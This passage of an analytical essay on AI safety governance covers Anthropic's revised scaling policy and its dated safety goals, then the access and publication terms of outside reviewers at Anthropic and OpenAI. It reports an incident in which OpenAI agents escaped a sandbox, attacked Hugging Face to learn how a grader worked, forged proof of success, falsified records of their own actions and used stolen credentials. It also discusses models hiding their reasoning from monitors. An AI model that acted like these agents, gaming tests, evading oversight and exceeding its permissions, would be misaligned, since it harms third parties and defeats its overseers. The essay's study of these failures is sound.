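Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and now works at Anthropic, had been pushing for the rewrite since February 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) mentions private feedback from people who saw previews, including many questions about how different audiences would take the announcement, but he doesn't name them. Under the policy, Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so no outsider had to agree.

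Karnofsky argued that rigid promises had made Anthropic less honest with itself. If staff concluded that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the old policy could have required safeguards that would take years to build. That gave them a reason to argue that it hadn't. He expected people to write more candid risk reports if they didn't face that consequence. He also thought that if Anthropic paused alone in the current political climate, it would look "deluded and over-alarmist" and its rivals would gain.

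Readers answered Karnofsky at length on the forum LessWrong. One wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to pause and that he should hold it to that. Another said people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky replied that his own writing had always allowed for exceptions if rivals raced ahead, and that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. The first critic accepted that Karnofsky had been consistent with him, but said other employees had told him only that Anthropic would revise the policy as it learned more, which is very different from making the whole promise depend on competitors.

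The critics seem right about this. An outsider who read the earlier versions would reasonably have expected Anthropic to adjust its tests and safeguards but keep the promise to pause. Karnofsky himself wished the original policy had sounded less like a unilateral commitment. His argument about honesty is a good reason to doubt that keeping the promise would have been wise, but outsiders can learn little about what a company will do from a promise it can withdraw once keeping it becomes difficult.

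Another reader asked why Karnofsky thought strict regulation hadn't arrived, since the European Union's code of practice allows a company to proceed only if it judges the systemic risks to be acceptable. One answer is that the company makes this judgment using its own framework, so relaxing the framework may also relax the company's legal duty.

Other critics cared most about how Anthropic had broken the promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi wrote that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments, but he thought breaking them officially showed more integrity than "silently breaking them later". Yudkowsky said he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. A reader of Zvi's post on LessWrong then asked where Yudkowsky had called the policy empty in advance.

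### What Anthropic changed after the criticism

On 2 April 2026, five weeks after version 3.0 of its safety policy, Anthropic issued version 3.1, explaining that readers had noted two unclear passages. This is the clearest case of outside readers changing a published safety policy, though Anthropic said that neither edit significantly changed the policy's substance.

One edit added a statement that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate. This corrected anyone who thought the company had ruled out pausing, but it didn't restore the promise.

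The other was about the threshold for AI that automates AI research. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of progress into one. This could mean either that AI capabilities would improve twice as fast or that researchers would become twice as productive. Anthropic chose the first meaning. In its example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined improvement of $3\times3=9$ times. Twice the rate of progress means two such years in one, or $9^2=81$ times. Doubling researchers' productivity would probably achieve less, because progress also depends on computing power.

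Further discussion led Anthropic to revise the threshold again in July. Because the threshold was meant to catch the start of runaway acceleration, Anthropic decided that a model wouldn't cross it if progress was steady or slowing, even if that progress was still dramatically faster than it would have been without AI.

Both clarifications adopted the reading under which a model would reach the threshold later. This matters because a heavily redacted risk report needs outside review only if it covers a model past that threshold. Anthropic says the edits express what it had always meant, which may well be true, but a critic who points out an ambiguity can't control how the company resolves it.

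Readers had also asked why Anthropic didn't immediately require outside review of its risk reports. Karnofsky replied that the company was already aiming to get regular reviews but wanted experience before committing to them, and he agreed that the threshold for requiring review should ideally be lower. In late April, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand a review at any time. Critics had asked for something very similar, though Anthropic didn't credit them for the change.

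Version 3.4 newly requires Anthropic to disclose when it has redacted something from a public risk report. But the company no longer has to show the completely unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance, only to at least 200 employees, so fewer people can check the public version against the full one. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the material as reasons for narrowing access.

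The critics had no visible effect on how the policy treats cybersecurity. Some had objected that version 3.0 had no threshold for models that can carry out cyberattacks, although OpenAI and Google both track that risk. Version 3.4 still had none when it took effect on 8 July, two days before OpenAI's models began breaking into Hugging Face. Anthropic had nevertheless been more cautious than its policy required, delaying the general release of its Mythos-class models until it had stronger protections against hacking.

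### What dated goals reveal

Anthropic replaced the promise to pause with a public list of safety goals, most with deadlines. Anthropic (2026) calls the list its Frontier Safety Roadmap and hopes that publishing the goals will push departments to work together on them. It doesn't treat them as hard commitments, but it promises to report whether it meets them. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the old wording, so readers can check what changed.

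| Goal | First deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Start ambitious "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | Anthropic reported on 2 April that it had started two |
| Report on how data retention affects safety | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; Anthropic later decided not to set a follow-up goal |
| Study how its work would run under extreme security | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
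| Publish a roadmap for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | On 8 July Anthropic said its policy framework fulfilled this |
| Uphold Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly achieved, then retired |
| Outdo outside testers at finding ways around safeguards | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October 2026 |

Anthropic moved the May deadline with ten days to go. It said it had shifted the resources to a broader security upgrade, which it thought would do more for safety. It had also become sceptical that it could run its work on isolated networks within the next year or two. This may have been the right decision, but without a published date, outsiders wouldn't have known the study was running four and a half months late.

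In October Anthropic reported that it had built a prototype and listed the security controls it would need. The original goal had also included matching physical security, which the company acknowledged it hadn't focused on. It is debatable whether that counts as "broadly achieved", but readers can judge for themselves because they have both the goal and the result.

Anthropic did better on its testing goal. It compared an automated system with the outsiders it pays to find ways around Claude's protections against biological weapons. The system attempted eight questions on each of three generations of safeguards. It beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the human contests took weeks or months.

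Anthropic's record on alignment is the most worrying. It first promised to update Claude's public constitution within 90 days of changing the version it used internally. In July it changed this to 90 days after deploying a model trained on the new version, and called the change a clarification. In October it said it had tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models, "though not as extensively as we had intended". It had also stopped routinely checking its training data against the constitution, because the check found nothing that other reviews had missed. Then it retired the whole goal while it considered a replacement.

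As of 19 October, Anthropic had dated goals for security, safeguards, internal monitoring and policy, but none under the heading of alignment. It still expected to be carrying out systematic alignment audits by the time AI could automate research, which it thought could happen as soon as early 2027. A badly chosen goal can waste researchers' time, so there may be good reasons for the gap. But a company that thinks such powerful AI could arrive within months ought to be able to name one alignment result it wants by a set date.

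Anthropic gave internal reasons for these changes and didn't credit outside critics for any of them. Its closest response to critics came in October, when it added a goal to publish, by 15 January 2027, a policy framework for controlling the pace of AI development, or explain why it hadn't. Critics of version 3.0 had complained that its plans for automated research covered theft, misuse and monitoring, but not the danger that AI progress might suddenly accelerate. Anthropic now wrote that "speed itself could become an important risk factor". The events of the summer may have influenced it more than the critics did.

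Karnofsky had admitted that nobody yet knew whether a roadmap would motivate the company as strongly as the old threat of a pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that Anthropic said missing its goals would "reflect poorly" on the company. That reputational pressure works only if outsiders keep checking whether Anthropic meets its goals.

### Google DeepMind's plan and the grades companies receive

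By 2025, Google DeepMind had given MIRI's staff much of what they asked for in 2022. In March 2023 Victoria Krakovna and Rohin Shah, two of its alignment researchers, posted an outline of their team's strategy on the Alignment Forum, where other researchers could question them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a long paper the company published in April 2025, sets out the assumptions behind its approach, including that AI progress would be roughly continuous, and concentrates on preventing misuse and misalignment. It is hard to say how much MIRI's challenge contributed, since the team was already discussing its work in public.

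A published plan can still be weak. In July 2025, three months after DeepMind's paper, the Future of Life Institute released a new edition of its AI Safety Index, which graded seven leading companies. None scored above a D for existential safety, the category that covers their plans for controlling AI at or above human level. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, but independent experts did the grading. The grades predate Anthropic's roadmap and OpenAI's safety cases, both of which deserve some credit.

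The main exchanges went as follows:

| Document | How outsiders could comment | Main criticism | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's alignment plan, 2022 | Leike welcomed critiques after publication | OpenAI hadn't explained when it would slow down | Leike wrote a longer defence; OpenAI kept the idea and built a larger team around it, then dissolved the team in 2024 |
| Altman's essay on AGI, 2023 | Soares and others read a draft | Releasing weaker systems first won't prevent a fatal mistake later | Altman softened some claims and added a sentence on the ratio of safety to capability progress |
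| OpenAI's safety page, 2025 | OpenAI asked for feedback | The company should have to prove its approach is safe | OpenAI introduced safety cases in 2026, after its models had escaped |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.0, 2026 | Private previews, then a public discussion | Anthropic had broken its promise to pause | Karnofsky replied at length; Anthropic clarified two passages and didn't restore the promise |
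| Anthropic's roadmap, 2026 | Readers can compare goals with results | It had no answer to a sudden acceleration of AI progress | Anthropic promised a policy framework, or an explanation, by January 2027 |

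## Can outside reviewers see enough and speak freely?

Readers can compare Anthropic's dated goals with its results because the company publishes both. They can't check a claim such as "our monitoring would catch a misaligned model" this way, since most of the evidence is in training records, logs and what employees know. A third-party assessor can examine that evidence for them, but readers then depend on what the company showed the assessor and let it publish.

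Outside reviewers' access and their freedom to speak have both changed quickly. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models before release. Testers can learn what a model can do this way, but little about how the company trained it or how staff use it internally.

### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) argued that there was a very low but not quite negligible risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. A model might, for example, hide weaknesses in code or poison the data used to train its successors. Anthropic described the report as practice for possible future duties under its safety policy and released it with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

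METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about ten weeks. METR's staff read the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, samples from Anthropic's alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to conclude that Claude Opus 4 was below one of the company's danger thresholds. They also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that it had not penalised the model during training for writing down thoughts about deception.

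That assumption matters because a model punished for writing down bad intentions may learn to keep them out of its written reasoning, where monitors would look for them. Anthropic first answered that the amount of such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked further, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Someone who read only the public text could not have found this, and Anthropic seems to have missed it until METR asked.

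METR agreed that the risk was low but thought part of Anthropic's argument was overconfident. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that some deception might not require written reasoning. A model could learn to recognise a test, or to keep quiet about a bad goal, almost automatically, and Anthropic's tests might not reveal it. METR still considered this unlikely, given the model's limited abilities. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three and nine, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the issues.

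Anthropic made fairly small redactions, mostly about how it trains its models and filters their data, and marked each one in the text. METR compared the redacted and full versions and judged the cuts reasonable. It also told readers which cuts affected its conclusions. These covered an estimate of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 and some details about how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a public description of what it had shown METR on these points.

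The review was limited because METR couldn't verify the estimates of computing power and had interviewed only one person by publication. METR had wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's answers to the checklist, to check whether theirs would match. Anthropic had asked for volunteers and let METR contact people privately.

Anthropic had the right to review METR's text before publication and changed nothing. That is a good sign, but METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion, so the company had little reason to interfere.

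### Reviews of documents, models and companies

In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to the unredacted text, and published its opinions of both an early draft and a revised one (METR, 2026). In May, it reviewed the section on models automating AI research in Anthropic's February risk report (METR, 2026). METR expected Anthropic to change the public report, and it published an updated review alongside the original, explaining how the two reviews differed.

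METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered whole companies instead of single documents. Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public facts could appear in the public one. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, and METR documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. A report on one company could not have shown that the problem was common to the whole industry.

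But reviewers' terms did not always improve. In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. METR warned readers of this at the top. OpenAI had given METR the model, a version without the usual safeguards, and answers to a questionnaire. METR was assessing the model but not how OpenAI contained it. About two weeks later, copies of Sol joined the break-in at Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests.

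### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation of the break-in. METR sent Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, who worked with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

OpenAI had planned for the investigators to spend two days in its offices. After they pointed out gaps in the data, it invited them back twice, for a total of six days. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the last visit, OpenAI added a much fuller set by simply searching for agents that had used the main message board, which brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short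 leash* reports that Cotra told the New York Times their view had changed "in big ways" over the six days, and that they had understood how the agents organised themselves only on the last day. If the investigation had ended after two days, the public would have received a considerably worse account.

METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared store of software packages. Around 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given the task of exploiting a software flaw that couldn't be exploited. They soon worked out how to forge the code that would prove success, but wrongly expected an automated grader to check how they had obtained it. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI had originally reported that they were after the test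 solutions, so the outside reviewers corrected the public account of the motive.

They also found that agents had learned to falsify the record of their own actions. At least 7% of the transcripts contained small experiments in doing this. The finding matters for any safety plan that depends on reading such records, and a company might not have been eager to publicise it.

### Why the investigators used AI to read the evidence

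Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens, the fragments of words that models process. Suppose the average was 2 million and that each investigator could read 20,000 tokens an hour, or about 250 words a minute, for ten hours a day. Three people reading for six days would get through

$$3\times 6\times 10\times 20{,}000=3.6\text{ million tokens},$$

which is less than two of the 1,300 transcripts. So they gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free access from OpenAI. METR took no other payment.

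Sol had also taken part in the attack. The Indian Express quotes Wijk describing the AI analysis as "very credulous". In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description. METR reports that one copy of Sol summarised this without making clear that it was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second copy, its reply suggested that the first copy might have exaggerated the problem, since the other agents had approved the plan. The investigators found no case of Sol lying to them but weren't confident they would have noticed.

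The investigators checked what they could by hand, and their main counts rest on more than one kind of evidence. Their account of what agents were thinking is less reliable, because Sol selected many of the anecdotes. More days on site or a different company's model would have helped.

### What OpenAI kept out of the investigation

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked for, about the period from 26 June to 13 July. The agreed scope excluded the improvised message boards that agents had been using in training since May, and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. The investigators also couldn't assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its planned repairs.

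Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, told the Times that they had covered "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the intrusion into OpenAI's infrastructure mattered more for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem.

The day before the agreement, METR had published its own proposal for such investigations. According to The Decoder, it wanted outsiders to be able to run the models involved and trace the misbehaviour back to training. The outsiders at OpenAI could do neither, because the company had locked away the main model, even from its own researchers, and the origins of the behaviour were out of scope. In November California sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the attorney general's allegation that the incident was one of 80 showing a "loss of control". The outside report can't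 help anyone judge that claim, because the question of whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern was also out of scope.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private report quoted the models' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 quotations, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they had noted it.

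In a more troubling footnote, the investigators wrote that METR depends on good relationships with companies, and that they knew a damaging report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They said this concern affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stood by their substantive claims. They deserve credit for admitting this, but readers can't tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher.

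METR and Redwood were working under even tighter publication terms on a separate project at OpenAI. From 21 July to 11 August, each had a researcher there looking for ways around the company's monitoring of internal agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI accompanied both researchers on site and that they used its devices, which never left the building. They could see internal code and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but only a broad summary was published. The researchers had agreed not to disclose redactions on their own, so readers can't know whether the summary leaves out anything important.

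### A detailed study with most of the evidence removed

From 12 August to 29 October, METR interviewed Anthropic staff and had access to the company's data on training, computing power and unreleased models to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the main result, published on 5 November: Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the current acceleration to the use of AI.

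Outsiders could not have worked this out from released models alone. The estimate published with one of Anthropic's recent models was 1.7 times, and METR's was higher because it included models the company hadn't released.

METR could publish its conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR provided a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and said the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the redactions covered some of the analysis of bottlenecks. A sceptic would most want to check that analysis, because bottlenecks determine whether AI R&D will keep accelerating.

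ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a defence by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speedup would be commercially sensitive and would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, worsening the risk METR was worried about.

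His argument is plausible for the details of a training method. It is harder to assess for the redactions as a whole, because commercial and safety reasons both favor redaction and only Anthropic and METR know what was removed. METR said that even its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence, so more readers would have been especially useful.

METR used its freedom to contradict Anthropic. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared the public and private versions of the company's August risk report and found that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration. thezvi quotes Cotra, who had read METR's findings and Anthropic's safety policy and thought the company had probably already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. McCandlish promised a report on where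 Anthropic stands against that policy.

### Anthropic gives six METR staff a desk

McCandlish said that study was separate from a larger commitment. On 12 September Amodei had called on companies to let outside evaluators work inside them, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do so. Amodei wanted the evaluators to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence".

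The terms under discussion were more restrictive at first. As late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters for The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies worried that evaluators might carry secrets to rivals. Ideas included having employees watch evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at a second at the same time. Anthropic said the description didn't fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

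The worry about leaks has some basis. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they can't access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture, and that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing what they cover.

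Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six evaluators as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. When the stakes justify it, the company will generally try to share architecture details too, after internal approval. METR keeps the team's work from its other researchers, including those who work with Anthropic on different projects.

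Only METR has these terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, does narrower work and needs approval to publish. A middle tier of evaluators will get more information and won't need approval, though Anthropic can still redact. The phrase "independently reviewed by outside experts" could therefore describe reviews with very different access and freedom to publish, even at the same company, so readers need to check which tier did the reviewing.

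Anthropic compared the six to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but admitted the comparison was imperfect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied that big banks get whole teams of examiners and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Krell's firm sells security services, but the experience at OpenAI supports his point, since three people there couldn't read the records of a single incident. Bank examiners also have a regulator's backing, whereas METR is at Anthropic by the company's invitation.

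### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme a month later, on 16 November. It divided the work among four organisations. thezvi quotes the terms at length.

Apollo Research will test four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures the company's own tests may have missed. Transluce will check the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will analyse OpenAI's models during training.

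| Assessor | What it examines | Announced size or length | Contact with employees | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices | Six people | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
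| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run | A short pilot | OpenAI's description lists records and models, not interviews | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in 2027 | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Findings, but nothing about models OpenAI uses only internally |
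| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | A short pilot | Works with OpenAI's researchers, who are its main audience | General lessons as the work goes on |

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The confirmation rule sensibly guards against publishing rumours, but it makes a worried employee's account less useful when OpenAI holds all the other evidence.

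Goodfire's role is close to a contractor's, as thezvi observes. Its findings may make OpenAI's models safer, but they probably won't serve as an audit. According to a report thezvi cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down.

### Altman's pledge and OpenAI's reply

In September, Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI employees can read the company's internal Slack messages and talk to colleagues without asking first. But according to Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, none of the four assessors can use Slack, and only two seem able to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes her on why interviews matter: "They tell you what you're missing."

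Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment was narrower than METR had proposed. METR had wanted a broad survey of misalignment that included internal incidents.

The three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed in the autumn all thought the company was retreating from the pledge. Korbak called it "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Balesni, quoted by thezvi, recalled watching auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. When Balesni asked colleagues why the negotiations were necessary after Altman's promise, none had a good answer. All three researchers have a grievance against OpenAI, but anyone can confirm the main point by comparing the terms with the pledge.

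OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects "to deepen these relationships over time". It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving access to the tools and models most important for assessing key safety claims.

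OpenAI had examples to follow, although nobody had agreed on a standard. Anthropic had announced wider terms a month earlier, and the day before that METR had proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication and be open about limits on access. A company can have reasons to start small, particularly with people it has not worked with before. That explains Transluce's six weeks better than it explains the restrictions on METR, since METR had already spent much of the summer inside OpenAI.

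OpenAI deserves credit for parts of the programme. METR can set its own priorities and design its own searches within its one training run, which it couldn't do under the seven questions of July. Four organisations with different methods are also less likely to miss a problem than one would be. thezvi concluded that the terms don't meet Altman's commitment, but still welcomed the programme as a first step.

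OpenAI linked its programme to a different promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it had agreed to "independent assessments of our safety controls". Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. OpenAI's programme may well satisfy that wording, which is much easier to meet than a promise of employee-like access.

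### Which terms matter most to a reader

A reviewer's right to describe what is missing from a published report matters more than how much the company removes, because people who have only that report need above all to know whether the company removed anything that could change its meaning. Anthropic's cuts in November were far heavier than those in the 2025 sabotage report, but METR's warning let readers treat the result with caution. Readers get no such help with OpenAI's monitoring pilot.

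That right doesn't help with things the reviewer never saw. For those, the freedom to choose questions and interviewees matters more. Suppose one in ten relevant employees knows of a serious problem that the company's documents don't mention, and would describe it if asked. One randomly chosen interview has a 10% chance of uncovering it, and twenty have an 88% chance, since $1-0.9^{20}\approx 0.88$. If the company picks all twenty interviewees, the chance could be close to zero, even if it picks them for innocent reasons such as seniority. By this measure, METR's terms at Anthropic differ greatly from Apollo's at OpenAI.

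Reviewers also need time, because they learn what to ask only after they have started. The company's veto has received more attention than time, scope or interviews, but a company that controls the scope and the interviews rarely needs a veto.

Payment is a smaller problem for METR than for most auditors because METR relies on donations. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But it still needs companies to give it access, and its footnote about the Hugging Face report shows that this dependence can influence an organisation even when the companies don't pay it. Only a rule that gives reviewers access without an invitation would remove that pressure.

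### Whether anyone is reviewing the strategy

Nearly all this work tests whether a company's statements about its models and safeguards are true. Apollo will judge four claims that OpenAI chose to make. METR reviewed the sabotage report and judged whether the risk from Opus 4 was low, as Anthropic said, but not how low the risk should be before a company goes ahead. As thezvi points out, none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. Checking that is a more modest task than judging whether the commitments are good.

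The study of Anthropic's acceleration went further, because a safety plan depends on how much time there is to carry it out. If models improve twice as fast, a safeguard that takes a year to build has to work on models that would previously have taken two years to develop. METR gave everyone else a reason to ask whether the plan is still adequate at the faster pace, though it didn't tell Anthropic to slow down.

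Two of the embedded arrangements could lead to similar work. Anthropic's terms cover the company's practices as well as its models, so METR could examine how Anthropic decides that a risk is acceptable. OpenAI intends to show Transluce in 2027 how it uses test results when deciding whether to release models. Neither arrangement gives the assessor a formal role in those decisions.

By early December METR had not yet listed a report from either embedded programme. It was featuring its Hugging Face investigation and its acceleration study, both done under separate agreements. Apollo's two reports will be an early test of OpenAI's terms, especially if Apollo finds that one of the four claims is wrong.

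## How much of a safety strategy has to stay secret?

A company's strongest reason to redact an assessor's report is that it covers dual-use capabilities, such as breaking into computers or helping design a pathogen. This is because an honest discussion of a model with these capabilities might seem to require explaining how it does these things. On this view, a company with such a model can't discuss its safety strategy openly at all.

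That would follow if the whole strategy were equally dangerous to publish, but its parts differ greatly in what they would teach an attacker.

### What each part would give away

Goals and stopping rules are the easiest part to publish. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out three tiers of hacking ability. A model can reach the top tier by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and writing working attacks on them without human help. Reading that definition doesn't teach anyone to hack. A rival might learn roughly when OpenAI would have to stop, which matters a little in a close race, but critics can't judge the strategy without knowing the rules.

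Threat models describe how somebody could use a model to do harm, or how the model could do harm itself. A detailed one might give an attacker an idea, as al-Qaeda once got the idea of biological weapons from American worries about them. But critics mainly need to know which dangers the company has studied and which it has set aside. For example, OpenAI discloses that its tiers for loss of control are still mostly exploratory, and that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. These disclosures show critics where the plan is incomplete without helping anyone build a weapon.

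The case for publishing test results is more mixed. According to Transformer, experts want companies to share benchmark scores, the results of attempts to break safeguards, and projections of risk with the measures planned for each. But attackers can learn from a high score which model is worth stealing, and rivals can learn how far ahead the company is. Publishing the test questions can be worse, because a biology question may itself contain dangerous information, and published questions can end up in a later model's training data, which spoils the test. A company can keep the questions private and still publish the scores, the method and how hard its testers tried.

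Safeguards are harder to discuss openly. Cryptographers design codes to stay secure even if the enemy knows everything except the key. A filter that blocks dangerous requests has no key, so someone with a copy of it can practise until something gets through. When OpenAI published a tool in 2019 for detecting text written by its own model, it acknowledged that the tool would also help people evade detection. Critics don't need to see a filter's design if they know how often skilled testers got past it and how long that took.

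OpenAI's published account of its security is very general, mentioning encryption, approval by more than one person, and sandboxes that restrict outgoing connections by default. About two months after OpenAI published it, the company's models got out of a sandbox and broke into Hugging Face. The account was too vague for an attacker to use or for a critic to find the weakness. Publishing a map of the network would have been foolish, but a reviewer with inside access could have tested the sandbox and told the public whether models could get out.

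A company's training methods interest mainly its rivals. Critics rarely need the full details, but they do need some facts, such as whether the company penalised a model for writing down bad intentions. Disclosing this reveals little about how to make a model more capable.

| Part of the strategy | What an attacker or rival would gain | What a critic needs | What the company could publish |
|---|---|---|---|
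| Goals and stopping rules | Almost nothing for an attacker; a rival learns when the company might pause | The exact rules and who applies them | Everything |
| Threat models | Ideas for attacks, if the scenarios are detailed | Which dangers the company has studied or set aside | The list and the reasoning, with detailed scenarios for chosen experts only |
| Test results | Which model is worth stealing, and how far ahead the company is | Scores, methods and how hard the testers tried | All of these, but not hazardous questions |
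| Safeguard design | Ways around the safeguards | How often skilled testers got through, and how quickly | Failure rates now, and each weakness once the company has fixed it |
| Security measures | A guide to the company's defences | Whether an independent team got in, or a model got out | An outline and the reviewer's verdict |
| Unpatched software flaws | A way into other people's systems | How many there are, how serious they are and how fast people are fixing them | Totals now, details after repair |
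| Training insights | Faster progress for a rival | Facts that affect safety, such as what training rewarded | Those facts now, methods later or never |

In most rows of the table, the information that would be dangerous to publish is technical detail, while critics need the rules, totals and reasons. What is dangerous to publish and what critics need overlap most for safeguards and security, where the public has to rely on someone who has seen the details.

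Details that are harmless separately can also reveal a secret when combined. For example, a rival might work out a training method from a test score, a date and a computing budget. A company therefore has good reason to have one team check everything it plans to release. But this risk is a weak reason to withhold the stopping rules, which would add almost nothing to what a rival could work out.

### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

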